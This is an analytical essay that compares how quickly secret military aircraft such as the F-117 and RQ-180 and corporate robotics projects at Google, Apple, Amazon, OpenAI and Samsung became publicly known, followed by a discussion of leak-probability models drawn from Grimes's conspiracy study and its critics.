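Cunningham's article in Airpower Journal, the US Air Force's professional journal, is the closest thing to an audit of how well outsiders can follow a secret project. He collected reports on the stealth fighter from 1975 onwards and compared them with what the Air Force had released by 1991. He used only unclassified sources, so he could not check claims about details that were still secret.

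In August 1976 Aviation Week reported that Lockheed had won the contract for a stealth demonstrator, a small experimental forerunner of the F-117. In June 1977 it named the engines, reported that Kelly Johnson was a consultant and predicted a first flight later that year. The demonstrators, code-named Have Blue, did start flying in 1977. The 1976 report appeared more than two years before Lockheed had a contract for the F-117 itself.

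Reporters were also fairly accurate about cost, fleet size and location. In October 1981 Aviation Week reported that the government had set aside $1 billion for 20 production aircraft and that they would fit inside a C-5 cargo plane. Lockheed later delivered them by C-5. In August 1986 the Washington Post put the fleet at about 50 and the cost at $7 billion. The official cost was $6.56 billion, and Lockheed had delivered 52 aircraft by November 1988. The Sacramento Bee described the base at Tonopah the day after the Post's article.

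One of the better inferences came from the crash of a different aircraft. In 1987 an old A-7 attack plane hit a hotel in Indianapolis and killed ten people. Reporters discovered that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the pilot who had died near Bakersfield. Some analysts correctly suggested that stealth pilots used A-7s to practise in daylight, because the secret aircraft flew only at night. Others wrongly thought the A-7s carried stealth electronics. The same coverage gave the price of a stealth fighter as $150 million, while the Air Force's figure was $42.6 million.

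Nearly everyone guessed the aircraft's shape wrong. Aviation Week called it rounded in 1981, and Newsweek printed a drawing that looked like an old Navy fighter. In 1985 the Testor Corporation released a plastic kit of the "F-19", with smooth curves and inward-leaning tail fins. Only the tip of the nose was right, and the F-19 designation was also wrong. But the kit sold especially well among Lockheed workers in Palmdale, which made it seem accurate, and at a hearing one member of Congress demanded to know how a model company could reproduce an aircraft that even members could not see.

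The kit's designer had reasoned sensibly from published research. But the real F-117 consisted of flat panels, because Lockheed's early software could calculate radar reflections in only two dimensions. An outsider who understood stealth but did not know about this limitation would expect curves. Testor's next kit, of an imaginary Soviet fighter, did have flat panels and came closer to the F-117 than anything else in public, though nobody outside the programme could have known that.

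The reports were thus most reliable on contracts, budgets and bases, which many people had to know about, and least reliable on details that only the engineers needed. A reader in 1986 would still have struggled to tell which reports were accurate. That year Newsweek claimed that more than 72 stealth fighters were in operation, and Aviation Week wrongly said that the aircraft steered partly by redirecting its engine exhaust.

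Cunningham concludes that none of the reports compromised the F-117 in operation. To counter or copy it, an enemy would have needed details of the radar-absorbing materials, internal structure and exhaust that the press never had. He describes a test in which the Air Force gave drawings of the aircraft to analysts who knew only what the media had published. They greatly overestimated how strongly it would reflect radar, so even an accurate picture would not have helped an enemy much. The F-117 did very well against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, although Iraq knew by then what it looked like.

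This is fairly good evidence that press reports did little damage, although Iraq was an easier opponent than the Soviet Union would have been. It is weaker evidence about leaks in general. In June 1986 two Lockheed employees revealed that hundreds of documents, tapes and photographs from the programme were missing. Cunningham thinks the missing material may have done more harm than any article, but he could not establish what Soviet intelligence had learned.

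He is more certain that the secrecy did harm. Pilots did extra jobs to keep the unit small and flew only at night, and he believes the resulting fatigue contributed to crashes. The Joint Chiefs reportedly decided against using the F-117 in the 1986 raid on Libya for fear of exposing it, even though it suited the mission.

### Secret drones

The nearest equivalent of a classified robot is a pilotless aircraft. The Skunk Works began studying one for the CIA in October 1962, and the Air Force took over the project the following year. The drone, called the D-21, was 43 feet long and could exceed three times the speed of sound. It was to launch from a larger aircraft, fly its mission, and return to a programmed point over international waters. There it would drop its payload, which another plane would catch in mid-air, and the drone would then self-destruct.

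The drone collided with its launch aircraft on its fourth test, in July 1966, and a crew member died. The Air Force then switched to launching it from B-52 bombers and sent it over China four times, beginning in November 1969. Robarge reports that none of these missions fully succeeded. The Air Force cancelled the project in July 1971. Someone who guessed in 1970 that the United States had a secret, extremely fast robot spy plane would have been right, although the plane hardly worked.

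Lockheed's later RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealth drone that observers first spotted in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and nicknamed the Beast of Kandahar. Its existence is now public, but Trevithick (2026), in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award*, notes that only two units are known to operate it and that details of what they do very rarely emerge.

On 18 March 2026, a very large stealth drone appeared over the air base at Larissa, Greece, apparently to make an emergency landing. A local spotter published much clearer videos in early April. Analysts identified the aircraft as the RQ-180, a spy drone made by Northrop Grumman. According to Up in the Sky's *Mysterieuze Amerikaanse stealthdrone gespot boven Griekenland* (2026), the new videos ruled out an earlier suggestion that it was the B-21 bomber, and the United States had still not confirmed that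 the RQ-180 existed.

The aircraft in the videos is probably an RQ-180. Verkkouutiset's *USA:n salainen RQ-180-lennokki kuvattiin taas* reports that two specialist publications, The War Zone and Air & Space Forces Magazine, both judged that it matched. But much of the coverage relies on the same few videos, so more articles add little evidence. 45eNord.ca's *Nouvelles vues de l’énorme drone furtif RQ-180 survolant la Grèce* (2026) describes two angled windows under the body, probably for cameras. Which sensors are behind them, and how well they work, is still guesswork.

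The drone's history is less certain. SDNA's *RQ-180*, a Greek account that draws partly on Aviation Week, dates its first flight to August 2010 and says that a $2 billion jump in Northrop's order backlog in 2008 had pointed to a large secret contract. If the flight date is right, the aircraft had been flying for more than 15 years before the public saw it clearly, though the trade press had already reported on it and the squadron that flies it. SDNA puts the drone's ceiling above 60,000 feet, while Business Standard's *RQ-180 stealth UAV sighted* says only that it exceeds 50,000.

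The Skunk Works can evidently be open about one drone while saying almost nothing about another. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Everything We Just Learned About The Vectis Collaborative Combat Aircraft* that in September 2026 the organisation discussed the air inlet and other design features of Vectis, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

### How long each kind of secret lasted

The table measures disclosure lags from the earliest firm date for each project. It gives the first reliable public report and the official confirmation separately, because for the F-117 they were seven years apart.

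| Kind of secret | Project and starting date | First reliable public report | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A-12, chosen August 1959 | Robarge mentions none before the announcement | 4.5 years, and only of a related aircraft |
| Existence | Have Blue, proposal accepted 1975 | About 1 year | About 5 years, for stealth work in general |
| Existence | F-117, contract November 1978 | About 3 years, for production funding | 10 years |
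| Existence | RQ-180, reported first flight August 2010 | Date uncertain; clear film after 15.5 years | None by April 2026 |
| Design | F-117's full outline | 10.5 years | 11.5 years, with dimensions |
| Design | Have Blue's appearance | None before the official release | About 16 years |
| Capability | F-117's performance in a major war | About 12 years | About 12 years |
| Capability | F-117's cost overruns and delays | About 14 years | About 14 years |

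These are only a few aircraft, and the American government built or bought all of them. Still, the existence of the F-117 and its forerunner leaked within about three years, while their shapes stayed hidden for over a decade. The RQ-180 is the best evidence that a state can keep an aircraft's existence secret for longer, but one can't say how much longer without a reliable starting date and a date for the first report.

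### What carries over to a private company

A robot company can copy many of the Skunk Works' methods, such as keeping the core team small, giving suppliers and new staff only the information they need, and testing at a remote site. Lockheed also reduced the risk of failure by taking engines, navigation equipment and other parts from existing aircraft. A robot maker that buys standard parts might also attract less notice from suppliers.

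A company would find the funding harder to copy. The government paid for the F-117 and took all 59 aircraft, so Lockheed never had to advertise it. In November 1963 the CIA's director told President Johnson that the A-12 and related aircraft had cost $400 million and would need $300 million more. A rich company could spend that much. But once the F-117 was ready, secrecy hindered even the government, because pilots needed to train with other units and commanders hesitated to send the aircraft into combat. A company that kept a finished robot secret would also lose sales.

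A company also lacks the state's legal powers. The state can imprison people who leak defence information, and it can investigate leaks, as it did during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The difference is greatest with people who never agreed to keep the secret. Officials could close the airspace over a crash site, arrange for military radar stations not to report the A-12, and require strangers who had seen a crash to sign secrecy agreements. If a company's robot fell over in a street, the company could do little except ask passers-by not to post the video.

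Robots can be kept indoors, which makes them much easier to hide from outside observers than aircraft. The secret aircraft needed a lot of airspace, so airline crews, photographers and crashes exposed them. A humanoid can walk, lift boxes and fold clothes in a windowless building for years. If outdoor sightings had been the main way secret aircraft became known, we could learn very little about robots from the record.

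But the first reports of the stealth fighter appeared before even the demonstrator had flown. They covered contracts, engines and the people involved, all of which a large robotics programme also has. A private company is therefore unlikely to keep the existence of a programme with thousands of workers secret for as long as the Pentagon officially denied the F-117, even if no outsider ever sees the robot. A team of 75 in one building would be easier to hide. The F-117 started with a team of that size, but turning the design into a working fleet took thousands of people.

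## Robot projects that companies kept quiet and that later became known

No law requires companies to release records of their old robot projects, so the history of private projects has to come from adverts, press reports and the companies' later admissions. OpenAI's robotics work is the best recent case because outsiders left dated records of what they knew at each stage. Google, Apple, Amazon and Samsung have also worked quietly on robots or self-driving cars, and Google's car was probably well ahead of any publicly known work.

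### OpenAI's first robotics team

OpenAI did robotics research openly in its early years. In 2019 it showed a robotic hand called Dactyl that could solve a Rubik's cube. It closed the team in October 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. The public found out only in mid-2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, mentioned it on a podcast. He explained that robotics had too little data for the kind of training OpenAI wanted to do.

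For about nine months, outsiders thought OpenAI was still running a project it had already ended. A company has an obvious reason to keep quiet about giving up. The late disclosure also confused the record. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* relays a Forbes report that dates the end of the project to 2021, the year the news came out.

### How OpenAI's return to robotics came out

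In February 2024 Figure, a Californian start-up that makes humanoids, announced a partnership with OpenAI and $675 million in new funding, some of it from OpenAI's investment arm. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted to put its AI systems into humanoid bodies. Figure would make those bodies, so people had little reason yet to think OpenAI was building its own. By May the technology press knew that OpenAI planned to return to robotics research. In November the hardware engineer Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on Meta's augmented-reality glasses, announced that she was joining OpenAI to lead robotics and consumer hardware.

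OpenAI started posting robotics jobs again in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*. The early adverts were for an engineer to work on robot sensors, another to work on parts such as gearboxes and motors, and a manager to oversee product development. The Decoder correctly inferred that OpenAI was returning to hardware as well as software. The laboratory opened the following month, so OpenAI had revealed the hardware project before the laboratory existed. It still kept the type of robot secret, since the adverts mentioned only "a broad range of robotic form factors".

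The new project's exact start date is unclear. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, writes that OpenAI rebuilt a stand-alone team in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the rebuilding from January 2025, and insiders told Business Insider that the laboratory opened in February 2025. These dates could all be right if a few researchers came first and the hardware staff and laboratory followed. The laboratory's opening has the firmest date, so it is the best starting point for measuring the disclosure lag, though measuring from the first researchers' arrival would make the lag up to a year longer.

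Also in February 2025, Figure ended the partnership and said it would develop its own AI for robots. In September, Wired reported that OpenAI's hiring pointed towards humanoids. Its evidence was OpenAI's recent hires, including Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for humanoid household robots, and job adverts that described training robots through teleoperation and simulation. Li's hiring was better evidence about the type of robot than the adverts, because any company building a robot arm needs people who understand sensors, but fewer need a specialist in household humanoids. *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) also listed trademark filings as a sign. OpenAI had not confirmed that it was building a humanoid, and most press reports said so.

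In January 2026 Business Insider published an account of OpenAI's robotics programme from people who knew it. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* gives extracts. The programme's laboratory was in San Francisco, in the same building as OpenAI's finance team, and employed about 100 data collectors who were teaching a robotic arm to do household tasks. The laboratory had more than quadrupled in size since February 2025, and the company planned a second one in Richmond, California. OpenAI declined to comment.

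This report revealed the laboratory's location and size, part of its method, and a little about its capabilities. One insider said that the hardware projects, including robotics, were in the early phases of development, and TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) adds that none of them was part of the company's core mission at the time. A source trying to impress a reporter could have described something more exciting than an arm learning chores, but someone who knew OpenAI's strategy may not have known the laboratory's best results.

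The week before Business Insider's story, OpenAI had publicly asked companies that manufacture in the United States to propose partnerships in consumer devices, robotics and data centres. It did not say how much it would spend or when. The request confirmed that OpenAI was interested in making robots in some quantity but included no details of their design. In the same month, OpenAI refused to discuss the laboratory with reporters but advertised publicly for manufacturers because it needed their help to build its products.

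### OpenAI's confirmation and the end of the separate team

By mid-2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking openly about the robotics team. He said it had grown out of a research programme on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh, and that its robots would first help specialists build infrastructure. Ticong, in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, called this goal more grounded than the race to build humanoids. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Wired had guessed wrong about the humanoid.

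In August 2026, about 18 months after the laboratory opened, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would build humanoid robots. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* dates the news to a TIME interview published on 26 August, in which OpenAI said it would "definitely" make humanoids. On the Sources podcast, Altman used the same word and added that the company would make robots of other shapes too. The two reports may go back to one conversation, so it is safer to count them as one confirmation. He then told Fortune that he expected a good demonstration in 2027 but that robots would not be walking the streets for several years after that. The Russian report *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее». Глава OpenAI анонсировал человекоподобного робота собственной разработки* (2026) carried the remark on 13 September. Some accounts therefore misdate the confirmation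 to September or even October.

Altman still would not describe the robot's body, and the company announced no prototype, but its careers page showed more about the project. Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) found 27 jobs under the search term "robotics" on 19 September, compared with 11 in May. They included openings for a gear designer, a supply-chain manager and a lawyer who would work only on robotics. Forbes had earlier counted 19 openings, but only in San Francisco, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that OpenAI added eight jobs in a few weeks.

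OpenAI's job advert *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* is for someone to take the company's actuators from their initial goals "through production readiness". The role covers motors, gears, sensing, electronics and firmware, so OpenAI evidently wanted its own robot joints, not just a model to run on someone else's machine. A second advert, *Operations Program Manager*, is for someone to manage OpenAI's data collection facilities and track operator productivity and equipment downtime, which suggests a large, routine operation. Neither advert covers how well any robot works.

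Then, on 13 November 2026, Shao reported in Fortune that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team, which the company confirmed when Fortune asked. The researchers had moved to the main research group, and the hardware and applied staff to the organisation that builds products. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, which Fortune's reporter found empty. OpenAI said it was still committed to robots, and it has not withdrawn the plan for a demonstration in 2027.

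OpenAI's explanation suggests that its robotics team had not made a secret breakthrough in robot control. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to control robots with models related to Sora, its video generator, which must represent how objects move. They changed their minds because general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, could control robots directly. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent based on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialised robot model tested. If the robotics team had secretly built a control model far better than these, OpenAI would have had little reason to change course because of Astra.

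That inference depends on OpenAI's account being true, and the company was also under pressure to cut costs. A simulation also doesn't show much about a real hand. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force. But if a team with its own actuators and 100 data collectors were years ahead, one would expect it to have made a breakthrough in this skill, and OpenAI would probably have kept the team together.

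### Google's self-driving car

Google began its self-driving car project in early 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford researcher whose team had won DARPA's 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. It hired several other engineers from the same series of contests. Google did not discuss the project publicly until 9 October 2010, when the New York Times reported on it and Thrun described it on the company's blog. The Times reporter had ridden in one of the cars, so Google had clearly agreed to the disclosure by then.

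The cars were Toyota Priuses and an Audi with a spinning laser sensor on the roof. By October 2010 they had covered more than 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional human control, including about 1,000 without any. They had driven between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and down San Francisco's steep, winding Lombard Street.

Thousands of drivers must have passed Google's Priuses, and the sensor was in plain view. But Google was also photographing streets for its online maps from cars with equipment on their roofs, so anyone who wondered about the Priuses had an ordinary explanation. Each Prius also had a trained person in the driver's seat, which made the car look less independent than it was. Unseen people had the opposite effect at Tesla's 2024 event, where they made some of the robots look more independent than they were.

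Google kept the project's existence secret for about 21 months while testing the cars outdoors. The team was small, with about 15 engineers and a dozen or so hired drivers, which must have helped. The company also did not need to sell cars or raise money from outsiders. Once it disclosed the project, it also revealed some of the cars' capability by publishing their mileage, but it kept most of the software secret.

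### Google's robot companies and Amazon's home robot

In the second half of 2013, Google quietly bought seven robotics companies. They included Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoids, and several firms that worked on robot arms and machine vision. The New York Times reported the purchases on 4 December and interviewed Andy Rubin, who had led Android and now ran Google's robotics effort. About ten days later, Google confirmed that it had also bought Boston Dynamics, already famous for videos of its walking robots.

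Sellers, investors and staff knew about each purchase, yet the whole series stayed out of the news for about six months. Many of the companies had shown their robots before Google bought them, so outsiders knew roughly what the machines could do, but not that Google was bringing the companies together. Schaft's robot won a DARPA contest for disaster-response robots in front of spectators later that December.

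The Times expected the first uses to be in manufacturing and retail logistics, possibly in competition with Amazon. Google never sold such a robot from the programme. Rubin left in 2014, and in 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese group SoftBank. Someone who learned in the autumn of 2013 that Google was secretly buying leading robot companies could reasonably have expected something remarkable, but would have been mostly wrong.

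Amazon kept its home robot hidden for longer. Bloomberg reported in April 2018 that the company had been developing a domestic robot, code-named Vesta, for a few years and was hiring many more people for the project. Amazon had advertised some of these jobs publicly. Bloomberg's sources said the robot might use cameras to move around a home and might act as a kind of mobile version of Amazon's voice assistant.

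Amazon announced the robot, called Astro, in September 2021. It could patrol a house and had wheels, a screen for a face and a camera on a telescopic mast, but no arms. Bloomberg had described the robot well, but its sources had thought it might reach customers in 2019. On the day of the launch, the news site Motherboard published leaked documents and comments from people who had worked on Astro, one of whom expected it to fall down stairs. Amazon rejected that account. Neither side described a machine more advanced than the public had imagined. Amazon sold Astro by invitation and ended a version for businesses in 2024.

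### Apple's car

Apple began developing a car in 2014 and never announced it as a product. In early February 2015, people in the San Francisco area noticed vans leased to Apple with cameras on the roof, and some commentators guessed they were self-driving. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported from their own sources that Apple had a secret team working on a car. The Journal said the team, code-named Titan, had several hundred people.

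Apple later explained that the vans were collecting images for its maps. People who saw the vans were right that Apple had a car project, but the vans were not evidence of it. Google's self-driving cars, by contrast, were mistaken for mapping vehicles.

In a letter to the American road-safety regulator that became public in December 2016, Apple said it was investing heavily in automation and mentioned transport. The following April, California gave it a permit to test self-driving cars. In June 2017 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told Bloomberg that the company was working on autonomous systems, but would not say whether it intended to build a car. A criminal complaint against a former employee later revealed more about the project. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple had cancelled the project, which affected nearly 2,000 staff. The New York Times put the total cost at more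 than $10 billion.

For most of a decade, outsiders knew that Apple had a car project but not what the car would look like or whether it would have a steering wheel. Apple kept changing its plans, so the design may have seemed well hidden partly because Apple hadn't settled on one.

Outsiders got one measure of how well Apple's self-driving cars worked, because California required companies testing such cars to report how often a person had to take over or the system switched itself off. For 2018, Apple reported an average of about one mile between these events, and Waymo, formerly Google's car project, reported about 11,000. Companies counted the events differently, and Apple's engineers may have been especially cautious. But the gap is so large that Apple is very unlikely to have been ahead, despite spending billions in secret.

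### Samsung's humanoid

Samsung's humanoid shows how quickly news of a prototype can get out. At the end of 2024, Samsung had already said it would become the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean robot maker, and use the two firms' skills to develop humanoids. In July 2026 it formed a robotics division that reports to Roh Tae-moon, one of its chief executives. On 11 August, *Samsung reportedly starts making humanoid robots in-house* (Farooqui, 2026) cited a report that the company was building its own.

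On 26 November 2026, Samsung showed its board a prototype humanoid robot at a research centre in southern Seoul. Three days later, The Korea Times' *Samsung to debut its 1st humanoid robot at CES 2027* (2026) described the demonstration, in which the robot controlled its whole body and picked up and handled objects. Industry officials said that Samsung would unveil it at CES, a consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas, between 6 and 9 January 2027.

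According to the Bosnian news site Mondo, Reuters also reported the plan, citing a person familiar with it, so the story probably has more than one source. But much of the later coverage repeats The Korea Times. Mint's *Samsung’s first humanoid robot could debut at CES 2027* notes that, as of early December, Samsung had confirmed neither the robot nor the launch. The officials may have talked without permission, or the company may have welcomed the publicity five weeks before a trade fair.

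The demonstration shows little about what the robot can do, because nobody has published how often it succeeded or whether a person was controlling it. Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics laboratory in Samsung's new division, told Reuters in September that a 99% success rate would still not be good enough for a factory, which would want something closer to 99.99%. At 1,000 operations a day, a robot would fail ten times a day at the lower rate and once every ten days at the higher one.

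A public debut would not mean a product is near, either. Samsung first showed Ballie, a ball-shaped home robot, at CES in 2020. In January 2025 it said Ballie would go on sale that year, but then shelved it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Samsung expected to unveil first humanoid robot at CES in January*.

### How long the secrets lasted

In the last column of the table, "report" means the disclosure lag until the first solid press report, and "confirmation" means the lag until the company itself admitted the project.

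| Project and start | First outside sign | First solid press report | Company confirmation | Outcome | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's car, early 2009 | Test cars on public roads, taken for ordinary or mapping cars | October 2010 | October 2010, same day | Became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 | Report and confirmation: about 21 months |
| Google's robot companies, mid-2013 | None widely noticed | December 2013 | December 2013, same day | No major product; Boston Dynamics sold | Report and confirmation: about 6 months |
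| Apple's car, 2014 | Vans seen in February 2015, which were for maps | February 2015 | June 2017, for self-driving systems only | Cancelled in February 2024 | Report: about a year or less; partial confirmation: about 3 years |
| Amazon's home robot, a few years before 2018 | Job adverts, by early 2018 | April 2018 | September 2021 | Limited sale as Astro | Report: unknown, probably 1 to 3 years; confirmation: 3.4 years longer |
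| OpenAI's robotics laboratory, February 2025 | Job adverts, January 2025 | September 2025 for the team; January 2026 for the laboratory | August 2026, for a humanoid | Separate team dissolved by November 2026; demonstration planned for 2027 | Report: 7 or 11 months; confirmation: 18 months |
| Samsung's humanoid, division formed July 2026 | Stake in a robot maker, December 2024 | August 2026; prototype in November | None by early December 2026 | Debut expected in January 2027 | Report: about 1 month; confirmation: more than 4 months |

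Samsung's one-month lag is too short, because engineers had presumably started on the robot before the company formed the division. Amazon's start date is vague, and Apple's could fall anywhere in 2014. Even so, where the start date is reasonably clear, the press reported on every project within two years. That is somewhat faster than for the F-117, whose production funding became public after about three years.

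The companies' own confirmations were much less regular. Google confirmed its project as soon as the press reported it, Amazon waited more than three years after Bloomberg's story, and Apple never admitted to working on a car. A company's refusal to comment is therefore a poor guide to whether a project exists. All six projects became known, so this sample leaves out any that stayed secret.

### What outsiders got right and wrong

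Reporters were good at establishing that a project existed and what kind of machine it involved. Wired inferred from OpenAI's hiring that the company was working on a humanoid, almost a year before Altman confirmed it. Bloomberg described Amazon's robot fairly well three years before the launch, and the newspapers were right about Apple's car.

The news reports were less accurate about dates. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was aiming to have a car ready in 2019, and Bloomberg had given 2020. In 2020 Reuters reported a target of 2024, but Apple gave up that year. Amazon's robot came out at least two years later than Bloomberg's sources had hoped. These stories may have accurately reported what managers wanted at the time, in which case the managers also misjudged the dates.

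All the mistaken dates were too early, which means people who learned about the secret work expected too much of it. If companies often hid finished machines, at least some projects should have been further along than the leaks suggested. The sample is small, though, and a reporter is more likely to hear about a launch that managers are excited about than about one they have postponed.

Outsiders also tended to infer a company's plans from how it was organised. In September 2026 Huxiu read OpenAI's 27 job adverts as a bid to control everything from gears to AI models, and in October TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工* cited salaries of half a million dollars and a warehouse with a 14,000-amp electricity supply. Within weeks, OpenAI no longer had a separate robotics team. Both articles may still prove right about the hardware, since OpenAI kept the hardware staff. But the adverts did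 not show how the company would organise its researchers, or that it was losing faith in specialised robot models.

### Whether any of these projects hid a real lead

Google's car is the only one of these projects with good evidence that it was clearly ahead of the public state of the art. The best public comparison in 2009 was DARPA's November 2007 contest, in which driverless cars had to cover about 60 miles on a closed former air base in under six hours. Six teams finished. Google's cars drove much farther, on open roads in ordinary traffic.

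Google's lead was narrower on some measures than this suggests. In 1995 a German research car drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back, mainly on motorways. In October 2010, the same month as Google's disclosure, the Technical University of Braunschweig showed a car driving itself in ordinary city traffic. So the public already knew that both motorway and city driving were possible. But only Google had one system that could drive long distances on a great variety of roads.

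Google's lead can be estimated roughly from when another company publicly matched its work. In August 2013 Mercedes-Benz sent a car about 60 miles through German towns and countryside, with a driver who stepped in occasionally. This suggests Google was perhaps three years ahead in 2010. The Mercedes drive was shorter and covered one prepared route, so the lead may have been longer. But Google's announcement also encouraged other companies to invest, which would have shortened the lead.

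Google can't have had a lead of that size throughout the secret period. In early 2009 it had little more than what its engineers had learned in the public contests, and it built up the rest over the next 21 months. It showed the car at about the time it was completing the 1,000 miles of difficult routes that the founders had set as a goal. Google kept the work secret while the result was uncertain and disclosed it once the result was good, which fits the disclosure models better than the idea that firms hide their best machines.

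The other projects offer much less. Apple's reported results were far behind Waymo's, and Amazon's robot was modest when it appeared. Google's robot companies had mostly shown their machines already. OpenAI and Samsung could still surprise people in 2027, but reports so far describe an arm learning household tasks at OpenAI and a prototype that can pick things up at Samsung. Robots already shown in public can do both.

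Google was ahead, but its system still needed a person ready to take the wheel. The company took another ten years to offer the public driverless rides.

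## How insiders, departures and lawsuits reveal projects

Reporters learned of several of these company projects from people who worked on them. The chance of such a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret and the time they have to keep it. If N people know it for t years, and each has the same small chance p per year of disclosing it, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − e^(−pNt)

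where e is about 2.718 and pNt is the average number of disclosures to expect. The formula assumes that people leak independently of one another and that p doesn't change.

Insiders at OpenAI's laboratory in San Francisco, which is known to have roughly 110 people, spoke to a reporter within a year of its opening. If p is each person's chance of disclosing a project within a year, a laboratory of 110 people has about a 67% chance of a disclosure in that time when p is 1%, and about a 0.04% chance when p is four in a million. A company can lower the risk by telling fewer people. With ten people and a p of 1%, the chance is only about 10%. But the two values of p differ by a factor of 2,500, so most of the disagreement is about p.

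The choice of p also determines how much an outsider can conclude from silence. If p is 1%, a project with 110 insiders would go three years without a disclosure only about 4% of the time. An outsider who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the project existed should lower that estimate to about 1% after three years of silence. If p is four in a million, silence is almost certain whether or not the project exists, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

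### Where the figure of four in a million comes from

The lower rate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a study of whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that.

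PRISM was an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders and took the secret to have lasted six years, which gives a rate, p, of 4.09 in a million. In the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available. Grimes's figures of 6,700 people and 25 years give a rate of 4.20 in a million. The third case was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, where 500 people and six years give a much higher rate of 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to be generous to conspirators. Even so, he found that no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a risk of exposure below 5%.

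His formula differs from the one above in setting the expected number of leaks per year at 1 − (1 − p)^N, which cannot exceed one. This makes no practical difference when pN is small, but for 110 people at 1%, his version gives about a 49% chance of a leak within a year instead of 67%. It also gives a conspiracy of any size at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year, which is hard to believe for a conspiracy with millions of members.

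The paper also contained an error that Grimes later acknowledged. One of its graphs showed the chance that a secret had come out rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling as the conspirators died. This chance can never fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time as the number of insiders changes. He pointed out that his main conclusions assumed a constant number of conspirators, so the error didn't affect them. He used the corrected equation again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), critics objected that statisticians had published models with changing risks decades earlier, and that the numbers Grimes used in his model were unsupportable.

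The more serious problem is with the numbers. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated the rate p only from secrets that came out, which tends to make it too high. He also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as insiders, which makes the rate too low, since most NSA employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 people had known, the same method would give a rate 30 times higher. Grimes admits both uncertainties and thinks his generous head counts more than make up for the biased sample. He may be right, but nobody knows how many similar secrets never came out.

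Hagen's other main criticism is that one leak often fails to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees later disclosed related information. The public paid little attention until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee experiment before he succeeded in 1972. So p in Grimes's model is the rate at which insiders make disclosures that people believe, which is lower than the rate at which they talk.

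The table gives the chance of at least one disclosure in a year under the simple formula. Apple had told about 5,000 employees of its car project by 2018.

| Rate per person per year | 10 people | 110 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest, rounded) | 0.004% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest) | 0.2% | 2.7% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 67% | Almost 100% |

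### Why neither rate fits a robot company

Snowden risked decades in prison, whereas an engineer who tells a reporter about an unreleased robot mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Intelligence agencies also vet their staff far more thoroughly than companies do. Both differences suggest that p is higher for companies.

The motive for talking also differs, which could make p lower. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined a random sample of people from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 87% had reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons. Building an excellent robot in secret isn't wrongdoing, so engineers would lack that motive. They may still mention the robot out of pride, to recruit a friend, or by accident, and most product leaks probably start in these ways. Grimes's rate comes from cases of surveillance and medical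 abuse, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The 1% rate has a different weakness. It is roughly the result of counting the OpenAI story as one disclosure from 110 people in a year, but OpenAI's laboratory is in the record because people talked about it. If there were 100 secret laboratories of that size and the true rate were 0.1% per person per year, about ten of them would leak within a year. A researcher who picked one of those ten and divided one disclosure by 110 people would get 0.9%, which is nine times the true rate. A correct estimate would also count the people in the other 90 laboratories, who said nothing.

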